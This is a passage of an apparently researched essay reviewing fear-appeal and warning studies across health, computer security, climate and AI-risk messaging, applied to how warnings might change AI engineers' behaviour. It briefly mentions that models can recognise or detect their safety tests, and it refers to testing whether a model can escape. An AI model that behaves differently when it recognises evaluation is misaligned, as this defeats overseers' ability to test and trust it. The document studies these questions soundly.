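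Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, started from people's beliefs instead of the content of messages, and included only experiments that significantly raised people's appraisal of a risk, meaning how likely or severe they thought it was or how much emotion it caused them. Raising it had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions, across 217 comparisons, and 0.23 on behaviour, across 93. When experimenters also raised response efficacy and self-efficacy, the effects grew to 0.98 on intentions, based on only seven experiments, and 0.45 on behaviour. Making the recommended action less demanding also increased the effects.

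If 20 percent of engineers would report a concern without a warning, an effect of 0.23 would raise the share to about 27 percent and an effect of 0.45 would raise it to about 36 percent, using Bigsby and Albarracín's odds-ratio formula. These figures probably overstate how well warnings work. An engineer who reacts defensively to a briefing by deciding that the danger is exaggerated will not report a higher risk afterward. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the experiment fails to raise risk appraisal, and Sheeran and colleagues exclude it. Their results therefore show what happens after people believe a warning, but provide little evidence of how often people believe one.

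Bigsby and Albarracín distinguished between information that a remedy works and information about people's ability to carry it out. Their meta-analysis covered 84 manuscripts with 19,736 participants. They included only studies that measured intentions or behaviour and described the messages well enough for coders to classify. The average effect was 0.35 for warnings with information that the remedy works and 0.18 for warnings without it. Information about people's ability made no apparent difference, with an average effect of 0.29 when it was included and 0.31 when it wasn't.

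Self-efficacy may still be important. Two-thirds of the comparisons used messages with no self-efficacy information, and only one study in the collection, by Wurtele and Maddux in 1987, varied that information independently of response efficacy. Telling people that they can do something may also be a weak way to make them believe it.

### Testing threat and efficacy together

Witte's model predicts an interaction, meaning the effect of a threat depends on the level of efficacy. The invented figures below show how many engineers in four randomly assigned groups add a safety test after a briefing.

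| | No evidence that the test works | Evidence that the test works |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning | 20% | 22% |
| Strong warning | 20% | 35% |

Without the evidence, making the warning stronger adds nothing. With it, a stronger warning adds 13 percentage points. The evidence itself adds 2 points after a mild warning and 15 after a strong one. The interaction is the difference between the two differences, and it comes to 13 points whether one works down the columns or across the rows:

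(35 − 22) − (20 − 20) = (35 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 13

If there were no interaction, the stronger warning would add the same number of points in both columns. If the stronger warning backfired when engineers had no remedy, the bottom-left figure would be below 20 percent.

Comparing all four combinations of high and low threat and efficacy requires experiments that vary the two independently, and few have done so while also measuring behaviour. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only studies that did both, and found just six. Explaining this rule in a 2016 post on Sciencer, one of the three researchers argued that earlier reviews had included studies that could not fairly test fear, because a fair test must also raise people's confidence that they can remove the threat. In the six studies, threat affected behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and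 efficacy affected behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71).

There is more in these two numbers than first appears. Let x be the effect of threat when efficacy is low and y the effect of efficacy when threat is low. The two ways of calculating the interaction must agree, so

0.31 − x = 0.71 − y, which gives y − x = 0.40.

So x and y cannot both be zero, even though neither was statistically significant. Either efficacy helped people somewhat even when the threat was mild, or a stronger threat made people with low efficacy less likely to protect themselves, or both. The calculation is approximate because Peters and colleagues pooled each comparison separately. Still, their results are compatible with a backfire that six studies were too few to detect.

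Bigsby and Albarracín studied the same question but counted intentions as well as behaviour. They found 19 comparisons, with 2,166 participants, in which experimenters varied both fear and efficacy. Among people who had received a frightening message, adding efficacy information had an average effect of 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found.

Both figures are much larger than the difference of about 0.2 between warnings with and without efficacy information in the big collections. The studies' designs probably explain a good part of this. In the 19 comparisons, some of the low-efficacy messages cast doubt on the remedy, for instance by telling people that breast self-examination was difficult and less effective at finding cancer. The big collections usually compared a message that mentioned a remedy with one that didn't, and many people who read the message without a remedy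 would already have known what to do. Engineers who have just heard that a model can recognise its safety tests are more like the readers who were given reasons to doubt the remedy, so restoring their confidence in a remedy could matter more than the smaller figure suggests, provided the remedy deserves that confidence.

### Do warnings without a remedy backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about warnings that contain no efficacy statement. The strong hypothesis is that these warnings backfire, leaving people less inclined to protect themselves than a milder message or no message would. The weak hypothesis is that they work, but less well than warnings with an efficacy statement. These warnings had an average effect of 0.21, with an interval entirely above zero, which contradicts the strong hypothesis and supports the weak one.

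However, the coders classified messages, and a message without efficacy information can reach readers who are already confident that they can act. Suppose that 60 percent of an audience have this confidence and respond to a warning with an effect of 0.45, while the other 40 percent feel helpless and respond with −0.15. The average is 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.21, the same as Tannenbaum and colleagues found. These proportions are invented, but they show that the average effect can be positive even when a warning harms a large minority.

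The individual studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection suggest that people whose efficacy really is low generally respond little to a warning, and there is no firm evidence that they usually respond in the wrong direction. In a 2009 study by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect on the intentions of 277 people in the low-efficacy condition (−0.01) and a large effect on those of 278 people in the high-efficacy condition (0.81). In a study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, a stronger warning appeared to discourage people from seeking help when efficacy was low (−0.60) and to encourage them strongly when it was high (1.40). But each of those figures comes from only 22 people, and the interval around −0.60 runs from roughly −1.5 to 0.3. In a study of tetanus vaccination by Ordoñana and colleagues, the warning worked about equally well without efficacy information (0.59) and with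 it (0.52), perhaps because people already know how to get vaccinated.

Part of the dispute arises because researchers use "backfire" for two different outcomes. Witte and Allen found the most defensive responses after strong warnings with low efficacy, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled attitudes, intentions and behaviour and did not count denial or avoidance as outcomes. Both findings can be true. For example, a warning with no remedy might lead three engineers in a hundred to take up safety work and ten to stop reading about the subject. A survey that measured only safety work would show a success, even though the ten would be harder to reach next time.

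The size of the effect also depends on whether studies measure intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whatever outcomes a study had measured, so a study that only asked people for their opinion of smoking counts towards the 0.29. Peters and colleagues included only studies that measured behaviour, and across eight comparisons they found an overall effect of 0.11, which was not statistically significant. This is compatible with Sheeran and colleagues' 0.23 for behaviour, because eight comparisons leave wide uncertainty and Sheeran and colleagues excluded warnings that people did not take seriously.

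The argument became public over the pictures of diseased lungs and other damage on cigarette packets. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Kok, Peters and colleagues argued that confronting people emotionally with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only under "specific, rare circumstances". They held that threatened people may change if their efficacy is high, but react defensively if it is low. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* explains that Kok, Peters and colleagues were not convinced by the studies in which the pictures seemed to work, because the researchers had not taken smokers' self-efficacy into account. Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018) identifies one of their main premises as the claim that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working without high self-efficacy.

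*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published replies to Kok and colleagues. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, argued that recent studies had shown that pictorial warnings reduce smoking itself. Other critics accused Kok and colleagues of a one-sided reading of the literature.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The critics of Kok and colleagues were right that a warning can be worth giving even if it works on only some of its audience. If smokers quit more often when their packets carry pictures, a health ministry has a good reason to print them, whoever the quitters are. But Kok and colleagues were right that this average result doesn't show that the pictures work on smokers who think they can't quit, since the confident ones may account for the whole effect. By the end of the exchange,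 both sides accepted that threats do little at best for people with low efficacy unless something else raises it. They still disagreed about whether threats merely have little effect on those people or harm them. An AI company that sends one warning to its whole staff is in a similar position to the ministry, but a manager speaking to one discouraged engineer has more reason to heed Kok and colleagues.

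Many experiments on COVID-19 vaccines have since been added to the research, but they haven't settled the disagreement. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies with 27,323 participants, including studies that stressed what people lose by not getting vaccinated. Of the 38 studies that examined intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found a significant increase and four found a negligible or negative effect. In one of the four, Chinese adults who saw frightening posters were less willing to be vaccinated than those who saw posters without the fear appeal.

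Limbu and Huhmann counted results rather than conducting a meta-analysis, and such counts can mislead. If the true effect were 0.29, an experiment with 100 people in each group would reach statistical significance only about 54 percent of the time. So 18 successes out of 38 don't show that fear appeals fail half the time, though they do show how easily a single study can miss significance. Limbu and Huhmann also found that 82 percent of the studies in non-Western countries reported a significant increase, compared with 35 percent in Western ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, with effects of 0.47 in collectivist cultures and 0.26 in individualist ones, but it was not statistically significant.

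### From students to engineers

The people in these experiments were not much like AI engineers. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, the average participant was about 23 years old, 66 percent of the typical sample were women, and 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students. The average effect was 0.34 in student samples and 0.14 in samples of the general population. Tannenbaum and colleagues do not treat this as a real difference because the two confidence intervals overlap, but two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. The gap between these averages is 0.20, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.37, so working adults may well respond less than students do.

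Warnings also had larger effects in samples with more women, with d increasing by about 0.03 for each additional ten percentage points of women. Extrapolating this trend to a team that is 20 percent women gives an expected effect of about 0.15, about half the overall average, with a range of 0.04 to 0.26 because of uncertainty in the slope. But the topic of the warnings may explain part of the pattern, since some all-female samples heard about breast cancer and some all-male ones about reckless driving.

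Expertise could matter more than age or sex. Bigsby and Albarracín describe a 2008 study by Nabi, Roskos-Ewoldsen and Carpentier in which men who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject found a message with only efficacy information more persuasive than either a strong or a weak fear appeal. Women who considered themselves knowledgeable responded similarly to both kinds of message. One study of a health message is weak evidence about machine-learning researchers, but it fits the common-sense idea that people who already know about a danger get little from hearing about it again and more from hearing what to do.

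Most of the experiments were about health. Tannenbaum and colleagues found similar effects for health topics (0.28) and others (0.31), which is encouraging for other uses of fear appeals. Bigsby and Albarracín, however, found an average effect of only 0.06 for environmental and social topics, across 11 comparisons and 2,228 people, compared with 0.55 for cancer messages and 0.52 for messages about vaccines, weight and various diseases. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for the same kinds of environmental and social topics, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45.

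Environmental damage resembles AI risk in that one person's precautions won't protect her unless many others take them too. People might see little point in acting alone, which could explain the low figure. However, messages about dental hygiene did almost as badly in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis (0.10), even though people can look after their teeth without relying on others. Neither team of reviewers coded messages for collective efficacy, so the meta-analyses can't show whether a warning works better when it comes with a credible plan for joint action, such as an agreement between AI companies.

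The meta-analyses also contain little evidence about dangers to other people. In a 1965 experiment, Powell compared messages about a threat to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, the effects on attitudes were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively, each based on at most 28 men. If engineers responded similarly, they might react more to the thought of their own children than to "humanity" or "the country", but samples this small can easily produce such differences by chance.

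Engineers would also be acting over a much longer period than most of these experiments covered. In about four in five samples, researchers measured outcomes on the same day as the message. The effects were no smaller on average in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later, so there is no sign that warnings always wear off quickly. But moving into alignment research or resisting a release schedule can take months of effort, under pressure from colleagues and deadlines to do otherwise.

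Tannenbaum and colleagues suspect that people respond better to warnings from a respected institution or a close friend than to warnings from a company with something to gain, but too few experiments described their sources to test this. AI engineers often hear about catastrophe from the company that pays them to build the technology. They might take the warning more seriously because it seems to go against the company's interest. They might also dismiss it as marketing, or reason that the danger can't be so bad if their employer is still hiring.

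Some messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning or, for people who are proud of their driving, driving recklessly. Across 18 samples, these messages had an average effect of −0.11, the only negative average among the categories of message, behaviour and audience that Tannenbaum and colleagues tabulate. The interval runs from −0.41 to 0.18, so on average these messages could clearly backfire or modestly help. Messages that asked for the same kind of sacrifice without mentioning death had an average effect of 0.48, but that figure comes from only six samples and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.96.

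Tannenbaum and colleagues again conclude from the overlapping intervals that mentioning death made no difference, and they report that a regression analysis gave the same result. But the difference between the averages is 0.59, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.15. That difference could still be due to chance, because there were so few samples and the review made so many comparisons. Still, this comparison is the closest match in this literature to telling an engineer that the model she is proud of could kill everyone and that she should stop building it.

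Messages that mentioned death but recommended an action that could raise self-esteem did better, with an average effect of 0.39 across 15 samples and an interval from 0.11 to 0.67. A request to test the model more thoroughly before release might raise the self-esteem of an engineer who takes pride in careful work. No one has tried the two requests on engineers, and a difference between dieting and giving up a suntan is a weak basis for predicting how they would respond.

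## Warnings about computer security at work and about climate change

Most health warnings are meant to get people to protect their own bodies. An engineer who delays a release for another round of tests mostly protects other people, and she has to justify the delay to her manager. Computer security at work is similar, because an employee who follows a slow login procedure spends her own time protecting her employer's data. Climate change resembles AI risk in another way, because one person's sacrifice barely alters the danger.

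### Efficacy, threat and cost in security research

*A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 92 studies that applied Rogers's protection motivation theory to computer security. Response efficacy and self-efficacy had the largest average effects on security behaviour. Severity also predicted people's intentions, but the evidence on susceptibility was mixed, and response cost had no support as a predictor. *Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023), a meta-analysis of 383 studies, likewise found that efficacy predicted protection better than threat did, and that response costs "as currently measured" had no effect.

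The time and effort that a precaution requires probably do affect whether people take it. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which they did. In one, by Crossler and colleagues, time and inconvenience deterred employees from fully following their employer's rules about using their own devices for work. In the other, by Jenkins and colleagues, people's wish to save effort weakened the link between their intentions and what they did. Time and effort may therefore matter mainly after people have formed an intention. For example, an engineer can say in a survey that she will review an AI agent's logs every morning without yet spending any time on the reviews.

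The rewards of carrying on as before seem to matter more. In the 2023 meta-analysis, people who saw larger rewards in unsafe behaviour were much less motivated to protect themselves and more inclined to react defensively. Zou and colleagues cite a smaller review in which these rewards did not reliably predict intentions, though it covered few studies. The causation could also be reversed, if people who have already dismissed a danger then talk up the benefits of ignoring it. Still, this is one of the more relevant findings in security research for people who are well paid to build AI models.

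Mou and colleagues also found that the theory's predictions generally held more strongly in people's private lives than at work. This may be because a stolen password at work is mainly the employer's problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour*, which pooled 28 surveys, found correlations that were on average only 0.08 higher when the threat was to the person answering. An AI catastrophe would kill the engineer as well as everyone else, so the threat is personal, but her precautions protect her no more than they protect a stranger.

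### Telling people what to do

Most security studies only ask people about their intentions. *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges* (van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues, 2019) instead reports the observed behaviour of 2,024 internet users in five European countries after a warning. *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages* (van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego, 2016) gives detailed figures for four groups that also total 2,024. Participants bought desktop wallpaper from a mock online shop, and part of their fee depended on how safely they behaved.

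Before shopping, everyone saw a pop-up reminder to "navigate safely". One group saw only the reminder. A second group also read coping advice, which said that they could easily lower the risk by choosing secure connections, logging out and using strong passwords. A third group read a threat message about viruses and exposed personal data, and a fourth read both the advice and the threat message.

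| Behaviour | Reminder only | Coping advice | Threat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a secure connection that took 60 seconds | 83% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Paid €2 to a trusted vendor instead of downloading free | 52% | 63% | 67% | 68% |
| Password strength, from 0 to 6 | 3.03 | 3.44 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| Logged out afterwards | 18% | 36% | 18% | 32% |

Coping advice significantly improved all four behaviours compared with the reminder alone, although the gain in secure connections was small. The threat message significantly improved only the choice of vendor, and adding it to the coping advice did not significantly improve any of the four further.

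The results suggest that the threat message worked where customers could easily see the safer option. The shop showed the two vendors side by side and marked one as trusted, but neither the last screen nor the threat message told customers to log out. If so, frightening an engineer might be enough when the safer option is already on her screen, but not when she has to work out what it is. The customers also sacrificed little, and their fee rewarded safe choices, whereas an engineer who delays a release may get only complaints.

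After seeing the pop-up, 66.2 percent of the threat group did not finish the purchase, compared with 62.1 percent of those who saw only the reminder, a statistically significant difference. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego suggest that the message may have scared off the most cautious people, in which case the table understates its effect. Leaving a site that might infect one's computer is also a reasonable precaution. Engineers who take an alarming briefing most seriously may likewise leave before anyone surveys them.

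Zou and colleagues warned 1,386 people in the United States about an actual data breach that had exposed one of their passwords, and recommended changing it. Some participants also read about the possible consequences, some read instructions for changing the password, some read both and some read neither. Participants later reported whether they had changed the password.

| | Recommendation only | Instructions | Threat | Both |
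|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to change the password | 58.2% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
| Reported changing it | 22.7% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

Compared with the recommendation alone, only the threat message significantly raised intentions, and only the two messages together significantly raised reported action. These results are weak because tests comparing all four groups at once found no significant difference in either outcome.

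If Witte's model is right, the interaction between the two messages should be positive, but the reported actions give a slightly negative one:

(31.1 − 27.3) − (28.0 − 22.7) = −1.5 percentage points

The threat message had slightly less effect on people with instructions than on people without them. But the 95 percent interval extends about 10 points either side of this difference, so the experiment could easily have missed an interaction large enough to be useful. It was also a weak test of the model, because even people without instructions knew the remedy, and the instructions did not noticeably increase self-efficacy.

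Across all the groups, 62.6 percent intended to change the password, but only 27.2 percent reported doing so. Much of this gap had little to do with fear or denial. About three-quarters of those asked rated the account as unimportant. Some couldn't find an account at all, and others requested a password reset that never arrived. Engineers who agree with a warning but do nothing may have similarly ordinary reasons, such as a testing tool that doesn't work or an unanswered request for computing time.

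### Getting a warning noticed

People also have to notice a warning. Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth (2022), in *When information security depends on font size*, sent 1,486 people in the United Kingdom to a fictitious online sex shop, where a banner asked them to accept tracking cookies. Some banners warned of a serious threat, that the site could record every keypress and share the recording with other companies, while others warned of something harmless. The warning text was either slightly smaller than the rest of the banner's text or much larger.

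Without a warning, 22 percent of people declined the cookies. The serious warning in small type raised this to 40 percent, and the harmless warning in large type raised it to 42 percent. When the warning was both serious and large, 61 percent declined. That group took an average of 8 seconds to decide, compared with 3.3 seconds for people who saw no warning.

Prominence therefore mattered about as much as the danger itself. This is a reason to put a finding about a dangerous model at the top of a report instead of in an appendix. It is also a reason to interpret compliance cautiously, since many people obeyed a large red warning about a minor risk. Declining the cookies took one click, the same as accepting them, and larger type may have far less effect when the action takes an engineer a month.

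Repetition makes a warning less prominent. Ebert and colleagues note that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it, and may even ignore a new warning that looks like old ones. They cite research in which changing a warning's appearance slowed this decline. An engineer who has read dozens of posts about extinction may skim the next one even if it contains new evidence about the model she works on.

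### Prompts for software developers

Security advice can be aimed at developers as well as ordinary computer users, and developers decide how secure a product is for everyone else. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues tested advice that a programming tool displayed when someone used encryption insecurely. Of the participants who received it, 73 percent fixed their insecure code, though this figure doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the advice. Advice of this kind has several advantages. It arrives while the developer is working on the code, concerns a specific flaw and asks for a change she can make without anyone's permission.

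A general ethical prompt had much less effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 105 professional developers and 63 software engineering students to imagine that they had joined a company as lead developer and to choose what to do in 11 difficult situations, such as ones about collecting users' data, being honest with a customer or reporting a problem. About half first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and learned that the company's culture was based on it. Their choices did not differ significantly from the others' in any situation.

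The experiment could have missed a moderate effect because, with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points on any one question. The comparison group was also told that the company had strong ethical standards, so both groups received an ethical prompt. Still, the result suggests that adding a detailed code to a general appeal to ethics makes no large difference. An AI company that asks its engineers to "take safety seriously" should not expect an attached list of principles to add much.

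### A danger that nobody can stop alone

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested whether an emotional message could win support for climate action, even though one family's efforts barely affect the outcome. The 1,654 American parents in their analysis all read about two versions of 2050, one following little climate action and the other following ambitious policies. One group read a factual report. A second read an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050. The third read a similar letter from their own child in 2050, whose name and other details they had supplied.

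The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower in the stranger's letter group and 0.05 points lower in the child's letter group than among parents who read the report. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who gave was 3 to 4 percentage points higher in the letter groups. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out a gain of 9 or 10 points.

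The experiment shows that empathy for future people can rise without changing what parents support or give. It provides little evidence of how parents would have responded if the letters had frightened them, because the letters did not significantly change parents' reported fear, hope, guilt or motivation to act, and even the comparison group had read about a bad future.

Powdthavee and colleagues used a statistical model to explore why the extra empathy made no difference. The stranger's letter raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support for the policies. The model also found a negative link of −0.31 between the letter and support that empathy did not explain:

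0.63 × 0.52 − 0.31 ≈ 0.02

The two parts almost cancel out, possibly because the letters made success seem less likely. Parents who read the stranger's letter rated the good future, in which most of the public backs the climate policy, 0.42 points less likely than readers of the report did. The child's letter lowered the rating by 0.30 points. Parents who thought the good future was more likely also supported the policies more, by about 0.25 points for each point of likelihood.

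These ratings come close to measuring collective efficacy, because they concern whether enough other people will join in. If the link is causal, the stranger's letter reduced support by about 0.42 × 0.25 ≈ 0.1 points through its effect on these ratings. But people who support a policy may assume that others agree with them. Parents who thought the bad future was likely also supported the policies more, so optimism is at most part of the explanation.

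The three groups may also have stopped being comparable. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only parents who had opened both versions of 2050, which left 659 readers of the report, 515 of the stranger's letter and 480 of the child's. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82 percent of the first group remained, compared with 64 and 59 percent of the others. Parents may have given up on the letters because they found them less believable or more upsetting than the report, and those who gave up might have responded differently from those who carried on.

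Earlier research had been more encouraging. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues in 63 countries, which found that writing letters to future generations was among the most effective ways to increase support for climate policy. They also cite a study by Syropoulos and colleagues in which people who wrote to their own future child gave more to environmental causes than people who saw a general message. People in those studies wrote letters, while the American parents read machine-written letters. Writing may make people think through their own obligations, but nobody compared writing and reading directly.

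### When other people's choices decide the outcome

The parents' doubts matter because beliefs about other people can change whether joining in makes sense. Suppose that 100 engineers work at an AI company, which will delay a risky training run if at least 60 of them sign a letter. One engineer expects each of her 99 colleagues to sign with probability p, independently of the others. Her signature decides the outcome only if exactly 59 of them sign:

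P(her signature decides it) = C(99, 59) × p⁵⁹ × (1 − p)⁴⁰

C(99, 59) is the number of ways to choose 59 people from 99. If p is 0.6, the probability is about 8 percent, which is a lot of influence for one signature. The probability is practically zero if p is 0.3, because the letter will almost certainly fail, and if p is 0.9, because the letter will succeed without her.

A gloomy warning that lowered her estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.3 could stop her from signing even if it convinced her that the danger was real, which would be fatalism rather than denial. Telling her that nearly everyone has already signed could also weaken her reason to join, unless she wanted to support her colleagues or expected each new name to attract others. In reality, people are influenced by who else has signed, so the example understates what an early signatory can achieve.

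Together, the security and climate studies support specific advice about an action people can take themselves more than they support vivid appeals for a large collective effort. A lab could apply the security findings directly when it wants engineers to remove an agent's access to a payment system. Pressing for an industry-wide slowdown is closer to supporting a climate policy, and an engineer needs some reason to think that other people, including those at rival companies, will act too.

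### When people are paid to create the danger

An AI engineer may spend her working day improving the system that a warning describes, and a serious response could mean doing her job less well by her employer's standards. By contrast, an employee with a weak password may let a thief in, but writing the thief's software isn't part of her job, and most families add only a tiny share of the world's carbon emissions.

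The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a closer match. Software in some of the company's diesel cars detected regulators' inspections and reduced pollution only during them. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers objected to management but did not report their concerns to the authorities. The company has since paid $30 billion in compensation, and the extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

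One of the 11 situations that McNamara and colleagues presented resembled this scandal. Nineteen of the 63 students mentioned recognising it, and none of the 19 was willing to build the cheating software. The published results label the two choices only as A and B, but A must be the choice to cheat, because 47 students chose B and only 44 had not mentioned the scandal. Twelve students chose A, so about 27 percent of those 44 were willing to build the software.

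Among the professionals, 42 of 105 (40 percent) chose A, assuming they saw the choices in the same order. Yet 100 of the 105 considered ethical behaviour definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference in this group either. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study can't show whether remembering it would have changed the group's answers.

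McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting developers' decisions to news about the consequences of similar decisions could influence what developers decide. The students' answers fit this idea but do not prove it, because students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. An AI company could test the idea by reminding a random half of its engineers of a real failure in work similar to what they are currently doing.

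McNamara and colleagues also cite Harrington's study of employees who work with information systems. Codes of conduct had little effect on whether these employees misused computers, for example by writing viruses or sabotaging a competitor's security. Denial of responsibility had a larger effect. An engineer can accept all of a warning's claims about the danger and still deny responsibility if she believes that the decision belongs to her managers or that a rival company would build the same system without her.

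## Tests of AI risk messages on the public and on researchers

The largest and best-controlled experiments on warnings about AI test the public. Most people can't retrain a model or delay its release, so these experiments show what makes people believe in a danger or support a policy, but not what makes engineers change how they work. The few tests on AI researchers are more relevant to that question, but their samples are small and most had no control group.

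### Fearful and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, while the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them.

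The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 percent rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of people who read nothing. They were also a third as likely as that second group to rate it extremely low. Roniger's analysis suggests that the article worked mainly by frightening people, but that they also found it less credible, which weakened its effect. Engineers know more about AI than these readers did and might spot an exaggeration sooner.

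Support for policies followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with no article. Support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, which may partly explain their higher support. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more.

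The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear was associated with more support and hope with less. An AI company that tells its engineers that its safety research is going well could therefore encourage them to join that research while making them less inclined to ask for a slowdown.

Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles also had slightly stronger intentions than non-readers to look for more information about the risks and to talk about them within six months. The fearful article doesn't seem to have made people want to avoid the subject, at least straight away. But people stated these intentions just after reading, and nobody checked whether they acted on them.

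Roniger used only one article for each tone, so the articles' examples or style might explain some of the differences. The role of perceived efficacy is also uncertain, because people who already favour regulation may be more willing to believe that it works. Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Supporting a regulator also requires very little of a person, since somebody else does the regulating.

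### Whether extinction headlines distract people from present harms

Some critics say extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, for instance through biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

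The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

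After correction for the number of tests, only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remained statistically significant. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Even the effect on existential harm was less certain when Hoes and Gilardi measured it on a ten-point scale.

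The effect was also modest. Field's AI experts' answers to similar five-point questions had standard deviations of about 1.0 to 1.3. If the public's answers varied as much, the increases in the first row correspond to a d of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which is typical for a fear appeal.

The experiments can't show whether extinction warnings compete with other concerns for people's time, because participants can raise their ratings of both at once. A team that spends a week testing whether a model can escape has a week less to test it for bias. The control group saw no headlines, so reading any news about AI might account for part of the effect.

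Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. That is odd if the existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps people find a danger on that scale hard to picture, or rated its impact low because they thought it would never happen. Either way, telling them again how bad extinction would be may add little.

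### A warning that reduced trust in safety tests

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI with human terms such as "think" changes people's views of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. They analysed answers from 97 people in that group.

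After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result for loss of human control, the danger most central to extinction warnings, was inconclusive. The data favoured no change, by a factor of about 3, in how much responsibility people thought developers bear for harms.

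The loss of confidence in testing matters because safety tests are among engineers' main remedies. A warning that makes a danger more vivid can also lower response efficacy, and in Witte's model that combination pushes people towards fear control. Hou and colleagues did not measure defensive reactions, so their study does not test this prediction. Lower confidence may also be justified, since models can sometimes detect tests.

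However, the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people read. The question about AI's effect on society did not have this problem. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with the same readers' earlier ones. A stronger test would also compare the change in those answers with the change among the 718 people who read neutral descriptions of AI.

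Before-and-after comparisons can show very large changes. *AI x-risk in the news*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, reports that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people read an article from *The Economist*. The survey had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this rise came from the article and how much from people giving the answer they thought the surveyors wanted.

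### Arguments about doom and an argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polling that included a control message. Two researchers asked Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. If the arguments had no effect and people were equally likely to move either way, chance would produce an imbalance this large about 6 percent of the time.

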